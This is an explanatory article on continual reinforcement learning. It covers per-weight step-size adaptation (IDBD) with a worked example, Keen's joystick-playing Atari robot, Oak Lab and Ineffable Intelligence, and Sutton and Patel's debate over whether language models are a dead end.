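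Elsayed and colleagues also repeated the ant experiment, switching the floor between high friction and almost none every 2 million steps. Each time a floor returned, Stream-X did at least as well on it as it had the previous time. SAC, which used a buffer of a million steps, collapsed after the first switch and never recovered. Old data in the buffer probably explains the initial drop in performance, but the researchers point out that it can't explain a failure that lasted long after the buffer had refilled. They suggest loss of plasticity as a possible cause of the older methods' failures.

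These results are strong evidence that deep RL can work without replay, but much weaker evidence that it can learn for a lifetime. Nearly all the benchmark tasks stay the same throughout, and the researchers didn't determine whether the ant remembered its old way of walking or quickly learned it again. Their physical robot took about ten hours to learn to hold a heading in a busy laboratory, but a frozen network processed its camera images, and only the layers that used that network's output learned.

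### A separate step size for every weight

Sutton published a method in 1992 that might help a network remember. In the last section, the robot estimated the cost of a meter of travel with one step size, α. Its makers had to choose α, and the best choice depends on how fast the truth changes, as Kumar and colleagues show in their 2023 monograph. Sutton's method, called IDBD for Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta, learns a step size for each weight. The robot multiplies each input xᵢ by its weight wᵢ, adds up the results to get a prediction, and finds the error δ, which is the true value minus the prediction. It then updates three numbers for each input:

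βᵢ ← βᵢ + θ δ xᵢ hᵢ, with αᵢ = e^βᵢ

wᵢ ← wᵢ + αᵢ δ xᵢ

hᵢ ← hᵢ (1 − αᵢxᵢ²) + αᵢ δ xᵢ

The second line is the usual correction, except that each weight has its own step size, αᵢ. The third line updates hᵢ, a fading record of the weight's recent changes, and the term in brackets may not fall below zero. The first line compares the new correction with that record. The step size grows if both point the same way, because the weight has been moving too slowly, and shrinks if they point in opposite directions. The constant θ sets how quickly step sizes change.

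Suppose the robot has two inputs. A carpet sensor reads 1 on every meter, and each meter of carpet uses 2 units of charge. A broken microphone gives static of +1 or −1, unrelated to the battery. Both weights and both records start at 0, both step sizes start at 0.1, and θ is 0.1. On the first meter the static is +1, the prediction is 0 and the error is 2, so both weights and both records rise to 0.2. On the second meter the static is −1, so the weights cancel, the prediction is again 0 and the error is again 2. For the carpet, δxh = 2 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.4, so β rises by 0.04 and the step size grows to 0.104. For the static, δxh = −0.4, so the step size drops to 0.096.

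| Meter | Static | Error | Carpet step size | Static step size | Carpet weight | Static weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 2.00 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | −1 | 2.00 | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| 3 | +1 | 1.58 | 0.111 | 0.096 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| 4 | −1 | 1.58 | 0.120 | 0.094 | 0.77 | 0.01 |

The gap is small after four meters, but it widens each time the cost of carpet changes, because a run of errors then pushes the carpet weight in one direction while the corrections to the static's weight keep canceling out. If the cost stopped changing, the carpet's step size would eventually shrink too, as it should, because there would be nothing left to learn.

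A single step size would do nearly as well as separate ones with only two inputs, but not with one useful input and 999 channels of static. A shared step size of 0.001 removes each error exactly, but it spreads the correction over a thousand weights, so the useful weight moves only about a thousandth of the way to its correct value per meter. Above 0.002, the corrections overshoot so far that errors grow. IDBD can give the useful weight a large step size and the rest almost none. The OaK design also gives every weight its own step size, according to Sutton's NeurIPS abstract.

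IDBD still needs someone to choose θ. *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (2024) reports that making the target weights ten times smaller or larger shifted the best θ by five orders of magnitude but didn't change the best step size for plain gradient descent. *Learning Feature Relevance Through Step Size Adaptation in Temporal-Difference Learning* (2019) describes a runaway loop in which a bigger step size enlarges the record h, which raises the step size again. To prevent this, Sutton's original paper suggested limiting how far β can change in one update and setting a maximum for each step size. The 1992 method also covers only linear prediction with squared error. Xu and colleagues extended it to other kinds of error in 2018, as *MetaOptimize* (2024) notes. Deep networks are harder because a weight in an early layer affects the error only through all the layers above it, which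 makes a good record of its influence much harder to keep.

NetworkIDBD is Oak Lab's version of IDBD for neural networks. Sutton and Javed presented it in the company's first research post, in July 2026. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, they argue that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, and relatives such as Adam spread the correction for each error across all the weights and so absorb noise. In their tests, NetworkIDBD learned the real pattern where SGD failed to separate it from the noise. That is encouraging, but the company ran the tests itself, and selective step sizes should have an advantage when a signal is buried in noise. Testing whether old skills survive months of new learning would bear more directly on forgetting.

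### Is forgetting "totally curable"?

On the podcast, Sutton described a cure with two parts. Most weights should have tiny step sizes, so that a new example changes only the few that need to change, and the network should keep generating new units, as in continual backpropagation. He hoped to combine the two well "in the next couple years". "Curable" therefore means that he thinks he knows the cure. He may be right, but the evidence so far is that continual backpropagation restored plasticity, which is a separate problem from forgetting. In the 18-layer experiment, Dohare and colleagues kept training on the old classes so that forgetting would not affect the result.

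The idea of protecting important weights is also not new. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes elastic weight consolidation, a method DeepMind introduced in 2017 that slows changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Other researchers replay old data or add capacity for each new skill. Transformer nevertheless reports that forgetting is as inevitable in modern language models as it was in the first toy networks, and an IBM architect said that Google's recent Nested Learning, which updates parts of a network at different speeds, doesn't solve it either. Sutton can reply that IDBD learns from one continuous stream which weights to protect, without anybody dividing experience into tasks. This is a real difference and a reason to run the experiment, but it is not yet evidence that IDBD prevents forgetting.

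The two halves of the cure also conflict. Suppose the robot's dock has stayed in one place for a year, and IDBD has reduced the step size of the weight that stores its position to 0.0001. If someone then moves the dock, the record h barely grows, because it grows in proportion to the step size. With θ at 0.1 and a steady error of 1, the weight needs more than 500 corrections before its step size increases tenfold. A larger θ would speed this up but bring back the instability. New units could learn the new position instead, but the network would then have to learn which of the two memories to use.

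Developers also could not apply the cure to today's chatbots. Javed said on the podcast that a model would have to train from scratch with these algorithms, because it has to learn how to learn along with everything else. People at the language-model companies expect an easier path. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, quoted in Transformer, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

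According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, Oak Lab's self-described "holy grail" is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts. The networks in the experiments were far smaller. The one that learned the image pairs had fewer than ten million weights. The 18-layer one had about 11 million if it was of standard size, which is roughly 90,000 times fewer than Oak Lab's goal. The Pong player had to fit into the microcontroller's 512 KB. Dohare and colleagues said they couldn't run a systematic study on large language models because a single training run costs millions of dollars.

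Sutton argues that computers improve about a hundredfold in ten years, so a trillion-parameter learner that runs on 2,000 watts today would meet the 20-watt target in a decade. Javed thinks the right algorithm could use less than 2,000 watts. But he also said that storing a trillion parameters would by itself probably take more than 20 watts with current memory, and IDBD would have to store three trillion numbers, because it keeps β and h alongside every weight.

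## The companies: Keen Technologies, Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

Sutton and Javed worked at Keen Technologies until July 2026, when they left to found Oak Lab. Silver, once Sutton's student, had by then left DeepMind to run Ineffable Intelligence. All three companies expect general AI to learn from experience, but they disagree about where that experience should come from and how much computing power is needed.

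| | Keen Technologies | Oak Lab | Ineffable Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2022, Dallas | July 2026, Toronto or Edmonton | November 2025, London |
| Led by | John Carmack | Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed | David Silver |
| Money raised | $20 million in 2022 | No sum reported at launch | $1.1 billion |
| Source of experience | Physical robots playing Atari games | The agent's own life, plus models it learns itself | Worlds built to teach the agent |
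| Human data | None in its Atari experiments | Acceptable if learning never stops | None |
| Computing | One desktop computer per robot | 20 watts, as a long-term goal | Google's data centers and British supercomputers |

### Keen's first three years

John Carmack was the lead programmer of the video games Doom and Quake. He later built rockets at his own company, Armadillo Aerospace, and became chief technology officer of Oculus, the virtual-reality company that Meta bought in 2014. According to Dallas Innovates' *Legendary Dallas Innovator John Carmack Raises $20M for Artificial General Intelligence Startup* (2022), he became interested in general AI partly because Sam Altman tried to recruit him to OpenAI. He first planned to study it alone and at his own expense, as a "Victorian gentleman scientist".

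In August 2022 he raised $20 million for Keen instead. The investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross led the round, and Sequoia Capital and the heads of Stripe and Shopify joined. Carmack said he could have put up the money himself, but that risking other people's money would make him more disciplined. He resigned from his remaining role at Meta that December. At the time he thought general AI was probably less than a decade away, and imagined it as a "universal remote worker" that could do any job people do through a computer.

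Sutton joined in September 2023, after DeepMind closed the Edmonton laboratory he had helped lead, according to The Indian Express. Keen then had five people, The Logic reported, and Sutton was to lead its research into the basic principles of intelligence. He kept his professorship and his post as chief scientific advisor of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii). Amii announced that the two men were aiming for "a genuine AI prototype by 2030", including documented "signs of life" of general AI. It didn't specify what would count as a sign of life, so it will be hard to tell in 2030 whether they succeeded.

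Carmack described the company's progress at a conference in Edmonton in 2025, when the team had six people, including him and Sutton. In the slides for his talk, Keen Technologies' *Research Directions*, he admits that he started at too low a level, avoided larger experiments for too long, and spent time on Sega Master System games before settling on Atari. He also postponed his plan to have an agent learn from an endless wall of video.

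Programs already score well on most Atari games, so they are an odd choice for a company that wants to build general AI. Carmack chose them because researchers have a long record of published results to compare with, and he considers the games diverse and unbiased. Minecraft and Pokémon would add difficulties such as scrolling and three dimensions, but they also tempt researchers to read the game's internal data instead of the screen. His main point was that earlier programs had solved an easier problem, because their games paused until they acted. According to Notes by Lex's *John Carmack is working on game-playing robots*, he suggested a reality check for anyone who expects general-purpose robots soon, which is to ask a dancing humanoid robot to pick up a joystick and learn an obscure video game.

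### A robot at the joystick

Keen built a robot that does roughly this. Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) describes it as playing "a real Atari console". In the version that Keen later published, the joystick is a genuine Atari model, but a small computer, a Raspberry Pi, imitates the console and shows the game on a 5-inch screen (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, *Physical Atari*, 2026).

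A camera films the screen and sends the images to a desktop computer, where the agent chooses one of 18 possible moves. A device called the "Robotroller" then uses three motors to push the joystick or press its button. A consumer 3D printer can make the device's frame in about 12 hours. Javed and colleagues estimate that the whole system costs less than $1,000 to build.

The agent also needs a reward. Carmack reported in 2025 that reading the score off the screen was, surprisingly, the trickiest part of the project. Keen's solution was to show the reward next to the game as a printed pattern, similar to a barcode. One pattern means +1, another −1 and a third 0, and a separate pattern changes each time a new reward arrives so that the agent doesn't count the same one twice. This makes learning practical, but a robot cleaning a real office, for example, would get no such signal when it did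 something useful.

Much of the work went into stopping the robot from breaking. Screws came loose, plastic gears wore out, and so did the joystick, because the robot jerked it harder than people do. After the team made the movements smoother, a stuck motor would sometimes draw more and more current until someone restarted it by hand. The team added a "reflex": if the current passes a threshold, the software tells the motor to hold its present position and cuts its force for a thousandth of a second. The reflex is fixed code that runs beneath the learning agent, so the agent cannot unlearn it. Javed and colleagues suggest that similar reflexes could protect other robots from the agents that control them.

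### What delay does to learning

In Physical Atari, the game keeps running while the agent chooses its move, whereas a typical benchmark pauses it. Javed and colleagues measured a delay of about 165 milliseconds, close to human reaction time, between a signal appearing on the screen and the joystick registering the right response. This excludes the time a large network needs to choose its move. At 60 frames per second, the game advances about ten frames during the delay. If the ball in Pong moves two pixels per frame, it travels 20 pixels in that time, an eighth of the width of the screen.

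This breaks the assumption that the current observation is enough to choose the next action, which underlies the textbook loop of state and action. Suppose the camera shows the ball level with the robot's paddle. If the robot pushed "up" a tenth of a second ago, the paddle is about to rise and the robot should probably correct it. If the robot did nothing, the paddle will stay where it is and needs no correction. The image is the same in both cases, so the robot needs more information to choose. Keen's agent therefore receives a fading average of its own recent actions together with a blend of recent images.

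The delay also separates actions from their rewards. The agent handles this with a version of temporal-difference learning that looks 12 frames ahead before relying on its own estimate:

target = R₁ + γR₂ + … + γ¹¹R₁₂ + γ¹² × (estimated value from there on)

The agent receives 30 images per second, so 12 frames cover 0.4 seconds, more than twice the delay. The window therefore always includes the earliest effects of a push on the joystick. With Keen's discount factor γ of 0.99 per frame, a reward that arrives five frames late keeps 0.99⁵, or about 95%, of its value. The same discount applies whichever action the agent takes, so a constant delay barely changes which action looks best.

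That is probably why Carmack found that temporal-difference learning tolerates delay. He also found that the best agents from simulation perform poorly once delay is added, including those that use world models, which predict the effect of each action, and SPR, which trains a network to predict how its own summary of the screen will change. Such an agent learns which image follows the action "up". With a delay of five images, the next image shows the effect of whatever the agent did five images earlier, so the model attributes that effect to the wrong action.

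Carmack wants a more robust fix than simply shifting the record by five images, and the robot's mechanics suggest why. The delay varies somewhat with where the joystick starts and where it has to go. On the way, the joystick can also pass through positions that the game reads as other moves. In the game Atlantis, his robot kept firing to the side by mistake.

The agent also has to learn fast enough to keep up. It sends each move as soon as it has chosen it, then learns in the gap before the next image. It updates its network every four images, or about 150,000 times in a run of 600,000 images. A desktop computer can manage that, but the pace rules out the common practice of training on many copies of a game at once, which Carmack called "a crutch".

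### Six games and a second body

In the main experiment, the agent learned Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo separately, using the same settings for each. Each run lasted five and a half hours, and the researchers repeated every game at least four times. The agent improved at all six games, with consistent results across repetitions, and nobody had to step in during roughly 145 hours of play.

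The experiment shows that known methods can learn in real time on cheap hardware, but it gives less evidence of how well the robot played. Javed and colleagues report average reward per step, and because each reward can only be +1, 0 or −1, these averages can't be converted into game scores and compared with a person's. Carmack said in 2025 that human-level play looked feasible, "especially if talking to a remote big GPU", meaning a powerful processor elsewhere. Javed and colleagues don't claim to have reached that level.

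The second experiment matters more for continual learning. The researchers let agents learn for six hours on one Robotroller, then tested the policies on that device and on a second one built to the same design. The policies did worse on the second device in all six games. In Pong, the paddle moved toward the ball but kept narrowly missing it. In two of the games, the researchers let the agent keep learning on the second device, and its performance improved.

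A policy that stopped learning lost part of its skill on the second robot, even though the game was the same and the team had made the two robots as alike as it could. This fits the future Sutton described on Sequoia Capital's podcast, in which people copy a trained agent into a new robot and let the copy learn from there. But the frozen policy had trained on only one robot, which is about the worst possible preparation for a new one. A policy trained on ten slightly different Robotrollers might have handled an eleventh without further learning, though the researchers didn't try this.

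Keen's agent is also fairly conventional by the standards of the last two sections. It keeps a replay buffer, and each batch of 16 experiences contains the four most recent and 12 drawn at random. It trains most of its network with AdamW, a relative of the Adam method that Sutton wants to replace. Keen showed that an agent can learn on a robot for hours, but with tools that the Alberta group regards as stopgaps.

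### Many games in a row

A person who has played a hundred video games doesn't start the next one "like an idiot", as Carmack's slides put it, but programs mostly do. He cited Gato, a DeepMind system trained on many tasks, for which learning a new game from scratch worked better than building on what the system already knew. He also said that human players often ignore the score until the end, while RL agents depend on a steady flow of points.

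To measure progress on this, Carmack sketched a new benchmark, with question marks next to most of the details. An agent would play eight games in sequence, three times through, with 400,000 frames per game each time. Nobody would tell the agent which game it was playing, and only the last round would count. The total is 9.6 million frames, or about 44 hours at normal speed, and would take roughly as much computing as a popular existing test that gives an agent 400,000 frames on each of 26 games.

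The design would detect both failures described in the last section. An agent that forgets would start the third round as a beginner. An agent that has lost plasticity would do even worse, and this would show in the comparison with BBF, a strong existing program that learns each game from scratch.

Carmack asked whether a giant replay buffer might be enough to pass such a test, and added that using terabytes of storage "isn't crazy". Terabytes are probably reasonable for the benchmark, since one terabyte holds about 20 million uncompressed color images at the resolution Keen's agent uses, or nearly eight days of play at 30 images per second. An agent meant to learn for years would need hundreds of terabytes and would also have to decide which of its memories to replay. Carmack also warned that an agent learning from stored data can develop "a coherent fantasy untested by reality".

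Keen published the robot's design, as Carmack had promised on his slides, and the paper came with building instructions and code for the agent. The Reinforcement Learning Conference in Montréal scheduled the paper for August 15–17, 2026, a month after Javed and Sutton, two of the paper's five authors, had announced that they were leaving. The work predates their departure, so it is weak evidence of what Keen will do next. If nobody else has left, Carmack still has three of the researchers he listed in 2025: Joseph Modayil, Gloria Kennickell and Lucas Nestler.

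Modayil also worked, with Javed, on another robot that appeared in July. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) presents a physical version of the four-legged simulated ant that RL researchers commonly use. The robot learned to walk from scratch in about an hour of its own experience, both with SAC, the replay-based method that collapsed in the friction experiment described earlier, and with SARSA(λ), a temporal-difference method from the textbook.

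### Why Oak Lab broke away

Sutton and Javed announced Oak Lab on July 13, 2026. Their disagreement with Keen seems narrow. Sutton praised Carmack and described the new company as "a slightly different path toward understanding intelligence", The Next Web reported. He said that Keen and Oak Lab both believe in RL and in intelligence that comes from run-time experience. He and Javed differ in considering current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas", according to BetaKit.

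Carmack also questioned, on one of his slides, whether neural networks and backpropagation are "even the right thing". But he wrote on the same slide that Adam "is still very hard to beat", and Physical Atari uses one of its variants. Oak Lab promises algorithms that learn from each moment as it comes, without storing or replaying anything, and it directly criticized Adam and its relatives in its first research post, on NetworkIDBD. Keen tested how well existing methods work in the physical world, whereas Oak Lab wants to replace those methods first.

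Javed admits that Oak Lab's target of a trillion parameters on 20 watts is "impossible" with current technology. If such an agent handled 30 images per second, as Keen's robot does, and used every parameter for each image, it would have less than a trillionth of a joule for each use of a parameter. Even with much better chips, a 20-watt agent would probably have to use only a small part of its network at any moment.

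Sutton's broader ambition is a single design that holds knowledge at every scale, from muscle movements to planning a flight between cities, and keeps that knowledge correct without human help. A language model's knowledge stays in order because people check it and then freeze it. Sutton wants a mind that keeps changing and still settles "back into a good place rather than drifting off into crazy land". He considers this within reach but has not shown it in any system.

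Javed expects results to get worse before they get better. He thinks the large laboratories are stuck in a "local minimum", where any small change makes results worse, and that their products prevent them from accepting a temporary drop in performance. He may be right, since neural networks also went through long periods in which other methods did better. But because Oak Lab's founders expect poor early results, they won't see them as evidence against their approach, so it is important to know what would count as evidence against it. A fair test would be whether NetworkIDBD and its successors beat standard methods on small continual-learning problems designed by other people, because those don't require 20-watt hardware or a trillion parameters.

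The company plans to stay small. Javed said that they already had most of the first team in mind and would grow slowly to "maybe a handful or two or three", because everyone they hire has to share an unusual view of the field. None of the reports of the launch gives a funding amount. Sutton said on the podcast, which Sequoia partners hosted, that he had talked to them that day about investing. Sequoia had already backed Keen.

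Reports also differ on where Oak Lab is. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* and The Indian Express place it in Toronto. BetaKit, a Canadian technology site, filed the story under Edmonton, where Sutton is a professor. The company has so few people that both could be true.

### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver was among DeepMind's first employees and helped lead its work from AlphaGo to AlphaProof. In January 2026, Kahn reported that Silver had left without formally returning from a sabbatical (*Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*). Silver had told friends he wanted to get back to the "awe and wonder of solving the hardest problems in AI".

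British business records show that Geordie Rose, a Canadian entrepreneur and investor, incorporated Ineffable in November 2025, and that Silver became a director in January. Rose gave up his controlling stake a month later and left the board in July, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*. A spokesperson said that Rose was a friend who had helped Silver get started and that Silver does not consider him a cofounder.

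Investors competed hard for a share of Silver's company. Two Sequoia partners, Alfred Lin and Sonya Huang, flew to London to meet him, according to a Financial Times report summarized in The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*. In February the company was discussing a round of about $1 billion, at a valuation of $4 billion before the new money. It closed the round in April with $1.1 billion, the largest first round ever for a European startup. Welingelichte Kringen's *AI slaat verkeerde weg in, zegt toponderzoeker (en dit is zijn oplossing)*, a Dutch report, gives the final valuation as $5.1 billion, which equals the February valuation plus the $1.1 billion raised. The investors included Nvidia, Google and the British state.

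The British stake in Ineffable came through Sovereign AI, a government fund for AI companies, alongside the British Business Bank. Sovereign AI (2026) did not state the amount. The fund also offers the startups it backs, including Ineffable, help with visas and access to the country's largest AI supercomputers. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, presented the investment as a way to make Britain "an AI maker" and not just a buyer.

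In June, Ineffable chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power, using Nvidia's new Vera Rubin processors (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*; Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). Google and Nvidia are also investors in Ineffable, so part of the $1.1 billion will presumably go back to them.

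In September the company added six "cofounders", though Constantin (2026) pointed out in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* that none of them had founded it. Four came from DeepMind. Three of these, Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki and Junhyuk Oh, had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, the program that beat top players at StarCraft II. Their experience training agents in a complex simulated world suits a company whose plan depends on such worlds, and Oh will run RL at Ineffable. The fourth, Lasse Espeholt, had helped build Google's MetNet weather-forecasting models. Alexandre Laterre had been head of research at the AI company InstaDeep, and Heather Gorham had been a partner at Flying Fish, one of Ineffable's first investors.

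Ineffable Intelligence's investors have given the clearest description of its plan. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, describes a "superlearner" that would get all its knowledge, "from elementary motor skills to profound intellectual breakthroughs", from the consequences of its own actions. It would learn without pre-training, human data or imitation, "in a world built to teach it". Huang and Lin hope it will rediscover language, science and mathematics and then go further. This approach is stricter than DeepMind's with AlphaProof or Oak Lab's, which both leave room for human data.

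Huang and Lin write that Silver "is proving" that such agents can find non-human ways to reason, but the results they cite are all from DeepMind. Their main example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without studying human games and raised its rating from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. On the usual rating formula, a gap of 1,300 points means the stronger player would win about 1,800 games for each one it lost. Ineffable doesn't seem to have published an experiment yet, which is unsurprising since it raised its money in April.

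### Who builds the simulator?

Go suits this approach unusually well because its simulator is the game itself, so nothing the program learns there can turn out to be false against a human opponent. For an agent to learn about materials, medicine or people in a simulated world, someone has to build that world first.

Sutton and Javed think this is a mistake. When the Sequoia partners brought up self-driving cars, many of which train mostly in simulation, Javed asked how many engineers it had taken to build the simulator. He expects that they repeatedly found where it differed from the road and fixed it. "Why can't we just remove the human", he asked, and let the agent make these corrections itself? He still wants agents to learn in simulation, but in a model that each agent learns from its own experience and can correct when it proves wrong. So Oak Lab rejects only simulators that people build.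 Sutton applied the big world hypothesis to such simulators, arguing that they would miss even the friction and wear in a robot's motors.

The argument is especially strong against Ineffable, because a hand-built world brings back some of the human knowledge the company wants to do without. If engineers program the laws of motion into a simulator, an agent that "discovers" them has recovered what the engineers put in. Huang and Lin's hope for a machine that derives the laws of physics from first principles faces the same problem, because a simulated world contains only the physics its builders knew, including consequences they hadn't worked out.

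Those consequences can still be very valuable, as AlphaZero showed in chess, whose rules fit on a page. In mathematics, a proof checker enforces the rules exactly, but many theorems remain undiscovered. Ineffable's plan therefore looks strongest in fields where people can write down the rules but can't foresee where they lead, which probably include much of mathematics and programming, and perhaps parts of chemistry. It looks weakest for dealing with people, because although a simulated world can contain other learning agents, as in self-play, they would think more like the agent itself than like a customer or colleague.

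The evidence so far is mixed on whether physical skills are better learned on the robot or in simulation. Keen's policies performed worse after a change to the robot's body too small for anyone to have designed a simulator around it, which favors learning on the robot. But Lupu and colleagues trained walking policies for their ant robot in simulation, and these transferred to the real machine. Walking on four legs may tolerate more error than controlling a Pong paddle.

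Javed and colleagues have proposed the experiment that would most directly compare the two approaches. One agent would learn an Atari game in an ordinary simulator for hundreds of millions of frames, then play on the physical robot. Another would learn only on the robot, as Keen's agent did for a few hours. At 60 frames per second, 200 million frames are about 39 days of play, but a fast simulator can run them in far less time.

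## The argument that language models are a dead end

Keen, Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence are all betting that the largest AI companies have chosen the wrong method, or at least an incomplete one. The researchers disagree about how much language models can do, and most of them put the point more carefully than the headlines, which often call language models a "dead end".

### Who said it?

Sutton became linked to the phrase "dead end" through a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In *Richard Sutton*, Patel used the phrase in the title, the introduction and the first chapter heading, but Sutton doesn't use it in the conversation. He says that a system without a goal or a sense of better and worse is "starting in the wrong place". In May 2026, The Tech quoted Sutton as saying "dead end" without giving a source. In the MIT lecture it was covering, he said "we just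 have to see" whether another approach will supersede language models. He may have used the phrase elsewhere, but it looks like a headline writer's summary.

His other recent statements are also milder than the headlines. On Sequoia Capital's podcast he called language models "an amazing scientific breakthrough" and complained only that the technology "has to pretend to be all of AI". He estimated that fluent use of language makes up 20 to 25 percent of intelligence. Sequoia summarized this as language models representing about a quarter of intelligence, which isn't quite what he said, since today's models do more than use language fluently.

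In another 2026 talk, Sutton granted that some existing systems are already "capable of true creativity and true discovery", according to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. His examples include AlphaProof and Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, both of which contain a language model. He was criticizing "ordinary" generative AI, which doesn't evaluate its own output as it runs.

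Silver's published position is also hedged. He and Sutton write that imitating humans "in isolation" probably can't produce superhuman intelligence across many important tasks, but a company that adds RL to its language model no longer relies on imitation alone. Carmack's complaint that programs start each new game as beginners applies to RL agents as much as to chatbots.

LeCun, who is much blunter, called the industry's bet on language models reaching human-level intelligence "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). The phrase "dead end" in that article is again the writer's paraphrase, although NYU (2026) lists a New York Times article with a headline about him warning of a dead end. Unlike Sutton, he complains that developers neglect images, video, audio and other noisy data. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, declared "game over" when he heard about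 Sutton's interview. But in *Game over for pure LLMs*, he also noted that he and Sutton agree more about the problems than the solutions.

The argument for RL, as Sutton and his allies make it, rests on these premises:

- Intelligence requires a goal, and feedback from the world about progress toward it.
- Learning to imitate text provides neither.
- General methods that scale with computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge.
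- Human data limits what a system trained on it can learn.
- A model whose weights freeze at release can't adapt to the part of the world it encounters.

Someone who accepts all of these arguments might conclude that developers should start again with agents that learn from experience. A more modest conclusion is that language models need additions, which many of the people building them already believe.

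### Does predicting text count as a goal?

Sutton uses a definition from John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, who called intelligence the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Patel suggested that a language model's goal is to predict the next token (a word or word fragment). Sutton replied that this isn't a goal because it "doesn't change the world".

Sutton also argued that such a model has no "ground truth", meaning a result in the world that would show whether it had said the right thing. Pre-training teaches it what a person would say in a given situation, which in his view lets it predict people's words but not events. He therefore rejects the common idea that text gives a model a good "prior", a set of initial beliefs it can improve through experience. He thinks a belief can be a starting point only if something can later prove it right or wrong.

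Patel published a reply in October. Patel, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, argues that imitation is "just short horizon RL", with episodes one token long. A little mathematics shows how far this is true. Suppose a training text continues "the capital of France is" with "Paris", and the model gives that word probability p. Pre-training adjusts the weights to raise the logarithm of p. A trial-and-error learner would instead pick a word according to its own probabilities and get a reward of 1 if the word matched the text. Its expected reward is p, so it would adjust the weights to raise p itself. If ∇ stands for the change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest, the two are related by

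∇p = p × ∇log p

Pre-training and trial and error push the weights in the same direction, which supports Patel, but trial and error is slower because the model gets a reward only when it happens to pick the right word, which pre-training always supplies. If the model picks that word with probability p = 0.5, trial and error moves the weights half as far on average as pre-training does. If p is 0.001, it moves them a thousandth as far.

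Each pre-training episode also ends after the model predicts one word. When the can-collecting robot searches, it drains its battery, which changes what it can do next. The next word of a training text is the same whatever the model predicted. Pre-training is thus a kind of RL in which actions don't affect what happens next, and Sutton's objection to it holds.

The objection applies less well to finished models, because developers no longer stop at pre-training. A note on the blog hsu.cy (2025) attributes most of that year's progress to longer RL runs on problems with checkable answers, with models of roughly the same size as before. In these runs, a model writes a whole solution, each step affects the next, and a computer checks whether the result is correct. Getting a correct result is a goal by McCarthy's definition. Sutton replied to Patel in 2025 that mathematics is a special case, closer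 to planning with known rules, whereas "the empirical world has to be learned". He extended the exception to programming by including Claude Code on his 2026 list.

Still, these models learn very little from each attempt. As Patel points out, an attempt may run to tens of thousands of tokens and end in a single reward. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, and if the model fails 99 times out of 100, the average is about 0.08 bits. An agent built to Sutton's design would learn much more from the same attempt, because it would also train its world model on everything it observed. If researchers can get the design to work, the agent should need far less experience than language models need in today's RL.

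### Is human text a bad place to start?

When Patel asked why developers can't begin with a language model and add experience later, Sutton pointed to the history of AI research. In *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay that became very influential among the makers of language models, Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of that research and concluded that general methods that use computation are the most effective in the end, because computing power keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power will stay the same, so they are drawn to building their own knowledge into their programs. At MIT, Sutton said that doing so is satisfying in the short term but eventually "plateaus and even inhibits further progress". One of his examples was computer vision, where programs that learned to process images overtook programs that people had designed to detect edges.

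Sutton told Sequoia Capital that language models are both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They turned enormous amounts of computation into ability, but the internet is finite, so he expects their reliance on human knowledge to hold them back. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, largely agrees. Karpathy (2025) points out in *Animals vs Ghosts* that people write the training text, curate the fine-tuning examples and tune the mixture of RL problems.

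But the bitter lesson doesn't show that starting from human knowledge has to fail. Sutton told Patel that there is "never any reason why that has to be bad", but that in practice it always has been. He speculated that people become locked into the human-knowledge approach and then lose to people with more scalable methods. That is a prediction about how researchers behave. The companies don't seem quite so locked in, since the note on hsu.cy says that in 2025 they used computing power for RL that they had originally meant for pre-training. Sutton also told Patel that the lesson is an observation about one 70-year period and needn't apply to the next.

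Both sides cite Go. AlphaGo began by learning from human games, and its successor AlphaZero, which learned from scratch, was stronger. Sutton expects this pattern to continue. Patel replies that AlphaGo was already superhuman. Borrowing an analogy from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, he compares human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but which societies needed to get from water wheels to solar panels. He disagrees with Sutton mainly about the order of events. Patel thinks it likely that an agent starting from nothing will eventually beat everything trained before it, but he expects that language models may reach general AI first and then help to build that agent.

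Learning from scratch also has an advantage in Go that most tasks lack. A beginner that plays against a copy of itself wins about half its games, so it gets useful rewards from the start. An office task might instead take 100 correct actions in a row, with ten possible actions at each step and a reward only at the end. An agent that acts at random would succeed once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. An agent that has learned enough from text to get each action right 95% of the time would succeed about once in 170, which is often enough for RL to learn from.

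Karpathy saw this problem firsthand in Universe, an early OpenAI project he describes in *Andrej Karpathy*, Patel's October 2025 interview with him. Universe's agents tried to learn to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse, but they pressed keys more or less at random, and rewards were too rare for them to learn anything. Developers now train similar agents successfully, but they start from a language model. In the OaK design, the agent would set itself nearer targets, and a value function would reward progress toward distant ones. Nobody has shown this working on tasks like Universe's without human data.

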